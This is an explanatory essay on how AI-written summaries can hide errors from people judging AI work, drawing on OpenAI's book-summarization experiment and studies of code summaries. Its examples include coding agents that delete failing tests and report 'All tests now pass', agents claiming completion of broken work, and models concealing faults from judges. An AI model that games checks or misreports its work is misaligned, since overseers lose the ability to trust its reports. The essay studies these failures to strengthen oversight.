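# Hidden errors when people judge AI work through AI-written summaries

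## Why people judge AI work through AI-written summaries

People who check an AI system's work often rely on an AI-written summary because the work, or the material it has to match, is too long to read in the time they have. The summary makes the check feasible, but both the summary and the work can contain errors. If the summary's errors happen to hide those in the work, the person approves faulty work without noticing.

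*Summarizing books with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) describes an experiment in training a model to summarize whole books. Raters judged the model's summary of a book they had not read, using short chapter summaries that the same model had written. OpenAI chose this method because reading chapter summaries takes less time than reading the source text, which for a novel might be about 100,000 words. But if the book summary names the wrong man as the heroine's husband, a rater can catch the error only if the chapter summaries describe the marriage correctly.

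Every arrangement of this kind has four parts. The output is the work being judged, such as the book summary, a piece of code, an answer, or the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line). The judge is the person, or sometimes the model, that decides whether the output is good. The record is the full original, such as the book, the complete output, or the log of every step an agent took. The view is everything the judge sees when deciding. In the book example, the record is a whole novel and the view is a few pages.

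A summary is faithful if nothing in it contradicts the record and it includes everything the judgment depends on. The second condition is harder to meet because it changes with the question. For example, a chapter summary that omits a minor character's cough is good enough for someone rating the plot, but not for someone checking whether the book summary got the cause of death right.

### Reading time

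In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, the paper behind the book experiment, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to write a summary of it. That is more than 50 times as long as a single task on one small piece of the book. They estimated that the time needed for 100,000 labels on the pieces would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

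The cost of human evaluation matters because developers use people's judgments to train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs or pick the better of two. A reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models, and said that InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of the time, used about 20,000 hours of human feedback. It also said that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can evaluate the work accurately. Where they can't, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

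Human attention is still scarce. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a way to ration full human review, in which an automated lie detector checks a model's responses and sends the suspicious ones to expensive trusted reviewers. A developer could also pay for a small number of complete readings and hope that the training generalizes. Two thousand carefully read books could provide some useful training data, and Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated the cost of this approach but didn't try it. The shortage of human attention therefore makes summaries attractive but not strictly necessary.

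The shortage carries over from training to everyday use. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code these agents write. More than half found it difficult to review large changes or changes spread over many files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom felt they had to review everything again after each round of fixes because the agent might have changed code it wasn't asked to touch.

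*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, goes much further. It argues that agents should take over the inspection of agent-written code, because human reviewing capacity doesn't grow with agent output and reviews therefore turn into rubber stamps. The survey fits the premise about capacity better than the claim about rubber stamps, since 52% of respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. These answers are self-reported and the sample wasn't meant to be representative, so they can't settle the matter, but they suggest that many people are still trying to read the code.

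### Getting other models to help

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot evaluate well unaided. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes it as using AI to help people evaluate what AI is doing. His example is a model that writes an entire codebase containing subtle bugs that human reviewers are likely to miss.

In recursive reward modeling, an early and influential proposal, developers train models that help people evaluate other models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a repeating procedure. A user first trains an agent, A₁, by giving feedback on a task narrow enough to judge directly. The user then trains a more capable agent, A₂, on a broader task, with A₁ helping to evaluate it. Each new agent helps evaluate the next in the same way. The paper lists "summarizing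 large quantities of data" as one form this help can take.

Their example is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Judging each attempt would require reading a whole novel, so assistants extract the plotline, check the spelling, summarize how the characters develop, and so on. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and it requires each assistant's task to be simpler than the task it helps to judge.

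Two of their remarks apply directly to summaries. First, the evaluation has to cover every aspect of the result, because the new agent might optimize a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. A plot summary, for example, reveals little about the prose. Second, they left open whether mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger mistakes in the training of Aₖ, or whether the process can be set up to dampen them. If this accumulation of errors has a bound, they suggest, one could argue by something like mathematical induction that the whole chain is safe, since each agent's safety would support the next's, but the argument fails without a bound. They also allowed the agents to share parameters or even be copies of one another, which is roughly the situation in the book case.

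By 2022, AI assistance had become OpenAI's main approach to helping people evaluate models. The first example in its alignment plan was a model that summarizes books. Judging a summary of an unfamiliar book takes a long time, but the model "can assist human evaluation by writing chapter summaries". Another example was a model that critiques its own outputs, which OpenAI studied in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). The plan listed as a limitation that AI assistance could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, but OpenAI did not quantify that risk.

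### Summaries of the source and summaries of the work

The chapter summaries in the book case are source summaries, meaning they condense the material that the output has to match. An office worker uses a source summary when a chatbot drafts a letter about a ninety-page lease and the worker checks the draft against the chatbot's two-page summary of the lease. The plot summary in the fantasy-novel case is a work summary, which condenses the output itself. The most familiar work summary today is probably the paragraph a coding agent writes after editing a dozen files, explaining what it changed and why.

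Some developers rely on the agent's own summary of its work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described looking over the agent's final account of its changes to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Most of the developers interviewed never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. Several treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a reliable guide to what it then did, and participants often took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. But practice varied a lot, and another developer reads and approves every line. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were mostly giving agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at one company.

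Someone who reads every line of an agent's finished code can still miss actions that left no trace there, such as deleting a file or opening a password store. The full record therefore includes the log of the agent's actions. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit those actions, and 41% said they often encounter agents claiming completion while parts of the work are missing or broken. The 41% is a share of developers, so it doesn't measure how often closing reports are wrong. It also excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

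An error in a source summary gives the reader the wrong standard for judging the work. The office worker can compare every word of the letter with the digest and still approve a wrong notice period, because the digest contains the same error. To catch it, they need to open the lease. With a work summary, the developer still has the right standard, because they know what they asked for, but they are comparing their request with a description that may not match the code. To find out whether it does, they need to open the code or run it.

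### Four ways the two levels interact

With an output and a summary that can each be right or wrong, four combinations cause most of the trouble:

- The same mistake appears in both, so they agree. A chapter summary turns an invitation to dance into a marriage proposal, and the book summary has a proposal as well.
- The summary omits the output's error. A coding agent deletes a failing test, and its closing report doesn't mention the test.
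- The summary describes what the output should have been. A function returns the last item in a list, and the summary has it returning the smallest.
- The summary adds an error, so the judge rejects good work. The book summary correctly has a dance, the chapter summary has a proposal, and the rater marks the book summary down.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues found that their model misread a request for the heroine's hand, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, as a request for "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter makes clear that the man wants a dance, but the model had only the short passage. Whether such an error leads to a shared mistake or a false alarm depends on what the book summary contains. In the book case, a shared mistake seems more likely, because the model builds the book summary from the lower-level summaries and has no other source for the scene.

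In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to working programs and asked a model to explain the code in plain English before and after each change. One program stored its data in a heap, a structure that keeps the smallest item at the front. The researchers changed the function that fetched this item so that it fetched the last item instead. GPT-4 described both versions as returning "the smallest element in the heap". The researchers suggest that models tend to describe what code appears meant to do, and the function's name and surrounding code still pointed to the smallest item.

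The researchers also found omissions. In another program, they changed a function so that it returned nothing instead of a result. GPT-4's summary did not mention the return value either before or after the change, so nothing in it was false, but a reader could not have found the fault from it.

Shared mistakes, omissions and these accidental repairs all produce masked errors, which are errors in the output that the judge misses because the summary does not reveal them. A false alarm belongs with compounded errors, which grow or lead to new ones as work passes through successive summaries. The output was sound, but the summarizing step introduced a mistake, and whatever the judge does next builds on it. For example, a developer might tell the agent to "fix" code that already worked. A shared mistake can be both masked and compounded. If the book summary repeats the false proposal from a chapter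 summary and adds an engagement to explain it, the error has grown, but a rater who compares the two texts still finds that they agree.

A mistaken rejection is also more likely to be noticed than a mistaken approval. When a developer rejects good code, somebody usually opens it to repair it and may find that nothing was wrong. After an approval, nobody has a reason to check the code. In training, even a rejection may go unexamined, since it can become just a lower score. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the outputs are good, because masked errors also raise it.

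Khatib and colleagues could count the misses because they had used seeded errors, which are known errors put into an output on purpose to test whether the checking finds them. Across 150 altered versions of 50 short human-written programs, GPT-4's summaries reflected the change 49.3% of the time. Summaries from the later GPT-5.2 did so 85.3% of the time, still missing about one change in seven. The researchers also read the "before" and "after" summaries side by side and knew that something had changed, while a developer reading a closing report has only one summary and no hint that anything is wrong.

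## The book experiment: rating summaries against other summaries

In September 2021, OpenAI presented Wu and colleagues' book summarization project as the first large-scale experiment on scaling alignment techniques. The researchers planted no errors in the books, so they couldn't count masked errors directly, but they collected two kinds of rating that bear on the problem. During training, labelers rated each summary against the text the model had just read, either a passage of the book or a string of other summaries. At the end, people who had read the whole books rated the finished summaries, and their ratings were clearly lower than those given during training.

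### From passages to a whole book

The researchers started from GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A token is a word or part of a word, and a novel of 100,000 words is very roughly 130,000 tokens long. A simple program therefore cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage. The program then joined neighbouring summaries end to end, and the model summarized the result. These two steps were repeated until a single summary covered the book.

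| Level | What the model reads | Summaries per book | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | A handful | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | Usually 1 | 384 tokens |

The model reads the novel's original text only at level 0. At the top level, a novel of about 120,000 tokens has been reduced to a summary of at most 384.

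Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that the model reduced the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* to 72 passage summaries totalling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totalling 692 words, and then to a final summary of 116 words. In the final summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play he buys it to kill himself, and he tells the poison to go with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." That line probably caused the mistake, since a reader with only a page of the play could take it for a threat. Whichever level introduced the error, no later level corrected it.

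Errors could also spread from one summary to the next at the same level, because the model read each text along with as many of the preceding summaries from that level as would fit. Wu and colleagues added these summaries because a passage from the middle of a book makes little sense alone, and early tests showed that they helped.

### Training on comparisons

To train the model at a given point in the tree, the researchers first ran an existing model to produce the summaries below that point. Labelers then either wrote a summary of this input themselves, for the model to imitate, or picked the better of two that the model had written. A reward model learned from these choices to give each summary a score, r. If p is the probability that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B, the scores should satisfy

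log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

so a lead of one point means that labelers should prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushed the summarizing model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

Labelers took about 1.8 minutes per comparison at level 0, while writing a summary took about six and a half minutes. The comparison time includes a share of the time spent reading the passage, which was usually spread over three comparisons.

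The researchers treated every summary as a separate training episode and passed no reward from one part of the tree to another. A mistake in a passage summary could ruin the book summary without the model being penalized at level 0, if the labeler there had liked the passage summary. The model might not be penalized at the top either, because the book summary had repeated its input correctly.

### What the labelers compared each summary with

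The guidelines asked labelers to judge summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels also on some abstraction, meaning larger themes rather than a list of events. To be accurate, everything in a summary had to reflect "the original passage", but above level 0 that passage consisted of model-written summaries. Wu and colleagues told labelers to consider only how well a summary matched this passage, not the part of the book those summaries covered, so labelers had to treat the model-written summaries as true.

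The misread request for the heroine's hand in *Pride and Prejudice* shows what this rule can do. Wu and colleagues reported the mistake at level 0 and didn't report what became of it higher up, so the later steps here are what the rule implies and not something they observed:

1. The model turns the request for a dance into a marriage proposal. The labeler has Austen's own words at this level, but only the same short passage of them, and may well accept the marriage.
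2. The program joins this summary to its neighbours, and the model writes two summaries of the result. One has a proposal and the other has a dance. The labeler should mark down the dance, because nothing in the input supports it.
3. The reward model learns from that choice. At the next level the proposal is simply one of the events in the story, and the ambiguous word "hand" has disappeared.
4. The book summary includes the proposal. A labeler who checks it against the summaries below finds the proposal there too.

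The model could write the correct version at step 2 after reading only the wrong one because GPT-3's earlier training had already given it information about some famous books. When the researchers gave it a Harry Potter book with many of the names replaced, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. A model with similar information about Austen's work could correct the scene, and a labeler following the rule would count the correction as an invention.

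The rule would usually be right about this. For example, when summarizing a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, the model included characters from the main trilogy who don't appear in the prequel, and labelers needed some protection against such errors. But a labeler who sees only the lower summaries can't tell a remembered fact from a made-up one.

Labelers can notice some mistakes because they make the summaries inconsistent. If one summary has a proposal and the next has the couple finishing their dance, a careful labeler will suspect an error. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another less when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent, so low agreement can be a sign of confused inputs. But if a false proposal fit the plot, two labelers would both accept it, and their agreement would make the label look reliable.

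### Forty books read in full

For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book review site Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

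Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI described as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. So the model sometimes reached human level but was well below it on average.

Whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a book summary's score reflects the errors accumulated at every level beneath it. In the last of these steps, a labeler compares a summary of the whole book with the summaries it came from, so book summaries seem to have looked better to people who checked them against other summaries than to people who had read the books.

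Masked errors would produce that gap, but they may not account for all of it. Someone who has read the novel can also object that the summary leaves out its best parts or loses the point of the story. The researchers didn't separate these causes. A cleaner test would have had labelers rate a summary against its inputs, then read the book and rate the same summary again.

The labelers' most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed one character's actions to another. In its sample summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, the narrator's brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose three months after the parents reach America, and later a basketball player called Nana also dies of an overdose. The labeler's own summary has one brother, Nana, and one overdose. The model's summary scored 4 for accuracy.

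A summary of *Dear Edward* did much better, scoring 6 overall and 6 for accuracy. In the model's summary, Edward, the only survivor of a plane crash, gets a letter from Mark, who has left him $7.3 million. According to the human-written summary, Mark was a passenger on that plane, and Mark's brother gives Edward the money. The model seems to have attributed the letter to a man who was already dead. Nobody could notice this from the model's summary alone, because it never mentions that Mark was on board. The high score suggests that even the people who had read the book either missed the error or thought it minor.

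### A remedy the researchers didn't try

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues described a better arrangement, in which labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it was supposed to cover. Labelers could still use the model's lower-level summaries to save time, but could open the original whenever they needed to. The reward at the top of the tree would then reflect how well the summary matched the book itself. The researchers thought this might have helped with the accumulation of errors.

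They gave three reasons for not doing it: their models had short context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), the change would have complicated their software, and it would have made the labelers' job somewhat harder. The context window was a real obstacle because the reward model has to predict the labelers' choices. If a labeler rejected a proposal after looking up the scene in the novel, a reward model given only the summaries would lack the information needed to predict that rejection.

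Even if labelers had the book, they would have to know when to check it. Wu and colleagues imagined them doing so when the inputs were contradictory or confusing. Labelers would probably catch the dead man's letter this way if one of the input summaries mentioned Mark's death. But nothing about a false but plausible marriage proposal would prompt them to look, so they would also have to check some claims that seemed fine.

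### Details that never reach the top

Some failures occur even when every statement in the summaries is true. Wu and colleagues gave the example of love or resentment that builds through small details scattered across a book. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, even if the feeling is one of the book's main themes. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, because a clue may look trivial until the ending explains it.

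The guidelines made such losses more likely, since labelers usually marked a summary down for including small details without good reason. This is sensible for a single passage, but if the model follows the same rule 200 times, the book summary can miss a theme that any reader would have noticed, even when each passage summary is good by its own standard. The labeler rating the book summary has no reason to object, because the theme is also missing from the summaries it was written from.

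A small side experiment gives some idea of how much the summaries lost. The researchers took 100 questions from NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about books and film scripts, and carried each one through the whole tree. At every step, the model had to answer the question or, if it couldn't, summarize whatever seemed relevant to it. The researchers judged that the final texts correctly answered 29 questions and allowed a partial or inferred answer to another 8. Ordinary summaries of the same kind correctly answered 10 and allowed a partial or inferred answer to another 12.

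These aren't good estimates of accuracy, because the researchers marked the answers themselves and found that a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to a different book. Still, the model answered more questions when it carried each one through the tree, which shows that the books contained useful material that the general summaries had left out. But the model has to go through the whole book again for each question. The judge also has to know what to ask, and a rater who has never heard of the resentment between two characters won't ask about it.

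Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn how to divide the work instead of following a fixed rule. For example, when an unfamiliar character appeared in chapter nine, the model might query a helper that had read the first eight chapters to find out who the character was. That could have settled what the man in *Pride and Prejudice* wanted. The researchers doubted that this would solve every such problem. The scattered details give good reason for doubt, because no single passage would prompt the right question.

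### Trouble with training higher up

Wu and colleagues trained the model from the bottom of the tree upwards, starting with the opening passages of books, then adding the first level-1 summary above them, and finally moving to the whole tree. They found that models trained only on the opening part did about as well on whole books as those trained on the full tree, even though the last stage gave the model practice on the summaries that people would read. The last of their largest models to train on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

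One explanation they offered is that the labels gave a noisier training signal towards the top, because the input summaries were worse there and labelers agreed less when their inputs were less coherent. If labelers moved up before the lower summaries were good enough, the model would be learning from labels based on incoherent summaries.

The inputs also changed as the model learned. In each round, the model trained on summaries written by an earlier model, but when it worked through a book by itself, it read its own summaries. Wu and colleagues called this auto-induced distributional shift, and it was more severe later in a book and higher in the tree. They didn't measure it systematically, but they found that extra training at level 0 generally led to better-rated summaries at level 1, which suggests that some of the problems at higher levels came from the lower ones.

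The mix of tasks may also have mattered, though it doesn't explain the last model's disappointing results well. Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were at level 0, although most of the summaries in a real tree are at that level. The best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones, but the last model was worse at every level. The researchers had done little tuning of their largest models because of the cost, and they couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

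The result is therefore weak evidence about summary-based judging, since bad labels at the top are only one of several possible causes. The comparison also wasn't clean, because even the models trained on the opening part had learned from one level of model-written input.

### What the method made possible

Having people read whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much per label. Existing study guides wouldn't have been enough, because they typically cover a few hundred well-known books. One collection that Wu and colleagues cited had summaries for 439. The researchers also expected learning to be harder without the tree, because a model given a single score for a book summary would have to work out which of 100,000 words had led to it.

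With the tree, a labeler's task stays about the same size however long the book is. A book ten times as long has more passages and perhaps another level. This is the method's main attraction for oversight, because the same procedure could in principle extend to material that nobody could read in a lifetime. A model trained directly on complete books would probably write better summaries, but that training requires someone who can judge the complete result, and the project was meant as practice for cases where nobody can.

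Readers can also use the tree to trace a claim back to its source. A reader who doubts that Juliet is Romeo's intended victim can follow that claim down through the summaries to the passage it came from and see where it went wrong. OpenAI published an online tool for this. Tracing a claim takes minutes rather than the hours needed to reread a novel, and it works best for isolated facts.

During training, though, labelers compared each summary with the level immediately below instead of following these trails. Tracing also needs a claim to start from, so it can expose a false proposal but not a missing theme. And a reader has to be suspicious enough to try it. The trouble with the poison is obvious to anyone who knows the play, but other readers may never check.

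### After longer context windows

Many current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need a tree of summaries to summarize a book. A model that reads the whole chapter can tell that the man in *Pride and Prejudice* is asking for a dance. A reward model can also read the original text, which removes the main technical obstacle to the remedy that Wu and colleagues postponed.

A model that reads a book in one pass can still write a poor summary, and readers have found important events missing from later models' summaries. It also produces no smaller summaries along the way, so a person who wants to trace a claim has to search the book or ask the model to point to the passage.

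However, people haven't become any faster at reading. A developer might now need fewer human judgments and be able to spend more on each. If it had $2 million and needed only 1,000 judgments, it could spend $2,000 on each, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced professional's time. That is nearly enough time to read one of the novels in the 2021 experiment. This is far too expensive for routine use, and a person with ten minutes will still ask for chapter summaries.

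Both those chapter summaries and the book summary would now come from a model that has read the whole book, so the book summary no longer has to repeat mistakes from the chapter summaries, as it did in 2021. But if the same model writes both, it can misread a scene the same way twice, and the rater will again find that the two texts agree. How well the chapter summaries protect the rater then depends on how often the model makes the same mistake in both.

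## How errors at the two levels combine

The number of errors a judge misses depends on how often the summaries mislead and on whether they mislead about the outputs that are wrong. Two summarizers with the same average accuracy can therefore hide very different numbers of errors.

### The share of errors that get through

An error gets through when the output is wrong, the summary doesn't reveal it, and the judge approves. The share of all outputs for which this happens is

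P(output wrong) × P(summary does not reveal it, given wrong) × P(judge approves, given both)

A developer can carefully check a sample to estimate how many outputs are wrong. The last factor will be close to 1 if the judge relies on the summary. The middle factor is easy to misjudge because it concerns only the summaries of wrong outputs, while a summarizer's average accuracy covers all its summaries.

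Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs with a summary of each, and that 100 outputs are wrong and 100 summaries are misleading, meaning they give the wrong impression of whether the output is acceptable. A misleading summary hides the error if the output is wrong and causes a false alarm if the output is right.

If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, a tenth of the wrong outputs will have misleading summaries, which makes 10 masked errors. But if 60 of the misleading summaries belong to wrong outputs, there are 60 masked errors. Summary accuracy is 90% both times. For a judge who always follows the summary, the batch comes out like this:

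| | Unrelated mistakes | Clustered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 90 | 40 |
| Right outputs rejected | 90 | 40 |
| Right outputs approved | 810 | 860 |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Clustering makes the scheme look better to a developer who counts complaints about false alarms. The judge approves 100 more outputs and rejects 50 fewer good ones, but six times as many errors get through. If the judge also opened the full record for a random tenth of the outputs and caught every error there, the last factor would fall to 0.9, and the number of errors that get through would fall from 60 to 54.

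A score that counts true sentences is even less informative than the 90% figure, because a closing report with forty true sentences and no mention of a deleted test would get a perfect score.

Studies with seeded errors come closer to measuring the middle factor. If summaries missed errors at the rate GPT-5.2's did in the study by Khatib and colleagues, they would mask about 15 errors for every 100 wrong outputs. But a model may miss its own mistakes more often than it misses changes planted in other people's programs.

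Without knowing how the mistakes are related, one can only give a range. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and u is the share of summaries that are misleading, the share of outputs with masked errors lies between

max(0, e + u − 1) and min(e, u)

The overlap between two groups can't be larger than the smaller group. If the two groups add up to more than the whole batch, they have to overlap by at least the excess. In the example, both shares are 0.1, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 masked errors.

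A summarizer that is right 99% of the time could in principle still hide every error if only 1% of the outputs are wrong. On very hard work, where 60% of outputs are wrong and 50% of summaries mislead, at least 10% of the outputs must have masked errors, even if the two kinds of mistake overlap as little as possible.

### When the mistakes are related

The figure of 10 masked errors came from multiplying e by u. This is correct only if the mistakes are independent, meaning that a wrong output is no more likely than a right one to get a misleading summary.

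One reason to doubt independence is that some material is harder for both tasks. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 outputs deal with difficult material, where 40% of outputs are wrong and 40% of summaries mislead. For the other 800, both rates are 2.5%. The totals are still 100 wrong outputs and 100 misleading summaries. Even if the mistakes are independent within each group, the difficult group will have an average of 32 masked errors and the easy group 0.5. Because both kinds of mistake are concentrated in the same material, the total is more than three times the original 10.

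The overlap can be even larger if the output and the summary come from the same misreading. Training can also select for outputs whose errors go unnoticed.

But summaries can also be less likely to mislead when the work is faulty. If a program crashes, even a careless summary will probably mention it. A developer could also tell the summarizer to look for faults, or give it information that the model lacked when doing the work, such as test results. The misleading summaries would then mostly be false alarms about good work, and fewer than 10 errors would get through.

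How much this helps depends on whether the errors leave any trace. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model's written solutions to arithmetic word problems. In 67.1% of the failed first attempts, every equation was true. In one of them, the model wrongly multiplied the 16 eggs in the problem by the 3 eaten at breakfast, but made no mistakes after that. An automated detector flagged 12% of the solutions that had carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18.3% of the correct solutions. For that kind of error, a flag was therefore slight evidence that the solution was right.

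### Why agreement can be weak evidence

In the lease example, the office worker will feel reassured if the chatbot's letter and its digest both give a notice period of three months. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much reassurance is justified:

P(wrong, given agreement) = P(agreement, given wrong) × P(wrong) / P(agreement)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters give the wrong notice period, and the digest agrees with 95% of the 900 correct letters, or 855. The combined error then depends on how often the digest agrees with a wrong letter.

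If different people had written the letter and the digest, they would rarely agree on a wrong answer, because both would have to make a mistake and arrive at the same wrong number of months. If this happened for 2% of the wrong letters, 857 letters would match their digests, and 2 of those would be wrong. Agreement would have reduced the chance that a letter was wrong from 10% to about 0.2%.

If one model wrote both texts and repeated its mistake 60% of the time, 915 letters would match, and 60 of those would be wrong. The chance of an error would fall only to 6.6%. If the model repeated its mistake 95% of the time, the worker would learn nothing from agreement, because wrong letters would match as often as correct ones.

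The 60% is made up for the example, but models do repeat their own mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. To identify these errors, the researchers drew 15 more answers, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and checked whether they all meant the same as the original. For such an error, P(agreement, given wrong) is close to 1. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work showing that error detectors that look for disagreement do worse than chance on self-consistent errors.

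More reasoning by the model may not help with this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing anything else, and drew 74,944 answers across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A reasoning model might make fewer mistakes overall, but agreement between answers is then weaker evidence that a particular answer is correct.

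These experiments repeated the same question, whereas writing a letter and summarizing a lease are different tasks. Their errors could overlap less, for example because the model reads the clause more carefully when the letter depends on it. Using a different model for the digest should also reduce the overlap, though models from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

### Chains of summaries

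If each stage in a chain of summaries keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, the fact survives three stages with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The tree in the book experiment usually had four levels, which would lower the probability to about 66%. To keep 90% of the facts through three stages, each stage would have to keep about 96.5%.

This calculation assumes that a fact that survives one stage has a 90% chance of surviving the next. In practice, summarizers tend to keep the same sort of fact. If every stage would drop the same tenth of the original facts, 90% would survive any number of stages. If each of three stages would drop a different tenth, only 70% would survive. The average doesn't vary much, but it doesn't show which facts are lost, and a summary of a mystery novel may lose every clue.

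A lost fact matters when the judge needed it to expose an error. Suppose that each of 100 wrong outputs conflicts with one fact in the source, and that the judge sees only the third summary in a chain. At the 73% survival rate, the judge loses the chance to catch 27 of the errors. Some errors take two facts to expose, such as the dead man's letter in the *Dear Edward* summary. If the two facts survive independently, the judge sees both only 53% of the time.

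Chains also introduce errors. If each of three stages has a 10% chance of adding a false statement, and no later stage removes it, 27% of the final summaries will contain at least one. A later stage might instead drop the false statement or build on it.

### When right and wrong work look the same

A better judge can sometimes make up for a poor summary, for example when the summary contains a small inconsistency that only an expert would notice. But if the summary would be exactly the same whether the work is right or wrong, no judge can tell from it which is true.

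Imagine that one coding agent fixes a bug while another deletes the test that exposed it, and that both write a closing report consisting of the sentence "All tests now pass." The judge sees only this report. The argument takes three steps:

1. The judge's decision depends on the view, and perhaps on chance. So for any view v there is some probability, a(v), that the judge approves after seeing it.
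2. Both agents produce the same view, v.
3. The judge therefore approves the good fix with probability a(v) and the deleted test with probability a(v).

A suspicious judge who rejects the deleted test 70% of the time will also reject the good fix 70% of the time. An experienced judge may choose a more sensible value for a(v), but has to use the same value in both cases. *Wide Learning* (2026) gives a version of this proof that also covers judges who make random choices or have unlimited computing power.

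The same limit applies to people and to models. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) builds a business case with 26 Word documents and a data file that records whether a supplier has passed its background checks. Changing the status in the data file changes the correct decision from "go" to "rework" but leaves the text of all 26 documents unchanged. Neither a person nor a model can get both versions right from the Word documents alone. The paper calls this an "elementary observation" and uses it as a practical test of whether a task is ready for automation.

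With source summaries, the output can be the same in both cases while the source differs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a passage that might not mention cost or might give a price range per square foot. An output that quotes such a range would be invented in the first case and correct in the second. If the source summary leaves out prices, the judge can't tell which passage the output came from.

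Even so, a summary doesn't have to include everything. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* points out that a summary can safely treat two situations as the same if they call for the same verdict.

Identical views are an extreme case, but there is also a limit for views that are only similar. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) states it in terms of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right outputs that the judge approves and the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects. The best possible value is

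½ + ½ × TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the views that right and wrong outputs produce. It is 0 if the two groups produce the same views equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same view.

Suppose a fifth of wrong outputs have reports that reveal the error, and the rest have reports just like those of correct outputs. Then the total variation distance (TV) between the reports of wrong and correct outputs is 0.2, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 60%. A judge reaches it by rejecting only the outputs whose reports reveal an error. Rejecting some of the others would catch more errors, but would reject correct outputs at the same rate. A careless judge might score below 60%, so training can still help, but only up to that limit.

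### Ways around the limit

The proof only applies while the judge sees the same thing in both cases. If the judge opens the code and finds the deleted test, the two cases no longer look alike. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026), who also tested the argument with planted errors, notes that it doesn't cover judges who have tools, can retrieve documents or can inspect the state of the system the agent worked on. For the coding agents, running the original tests would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

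Memory can have the same effect. A rater who has read *Pride and Prejudice* remembers part of the record, so their view includes more than the text on the screen. This is one reason summaries are riskier for unfamiliar material, which is also the material people most want summarized.

Asking questions can also help, but only if the answers would differ between the two cases. "Did you change or delete any tests?" is a good question if the agent answers it accurately. If both agents answer "no", the judge has more to read but still can't tell the cases apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that asking a model to explain itself in text it already controls adds no independent source of information, and that protection against deliberate concealment has to come from a source the model can't influence. Questions are still worth asking because a model that isn't trying to hide anything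 may well give a useful answer, but the judge can't tell from the answers alone whether the model is trying to hide something.

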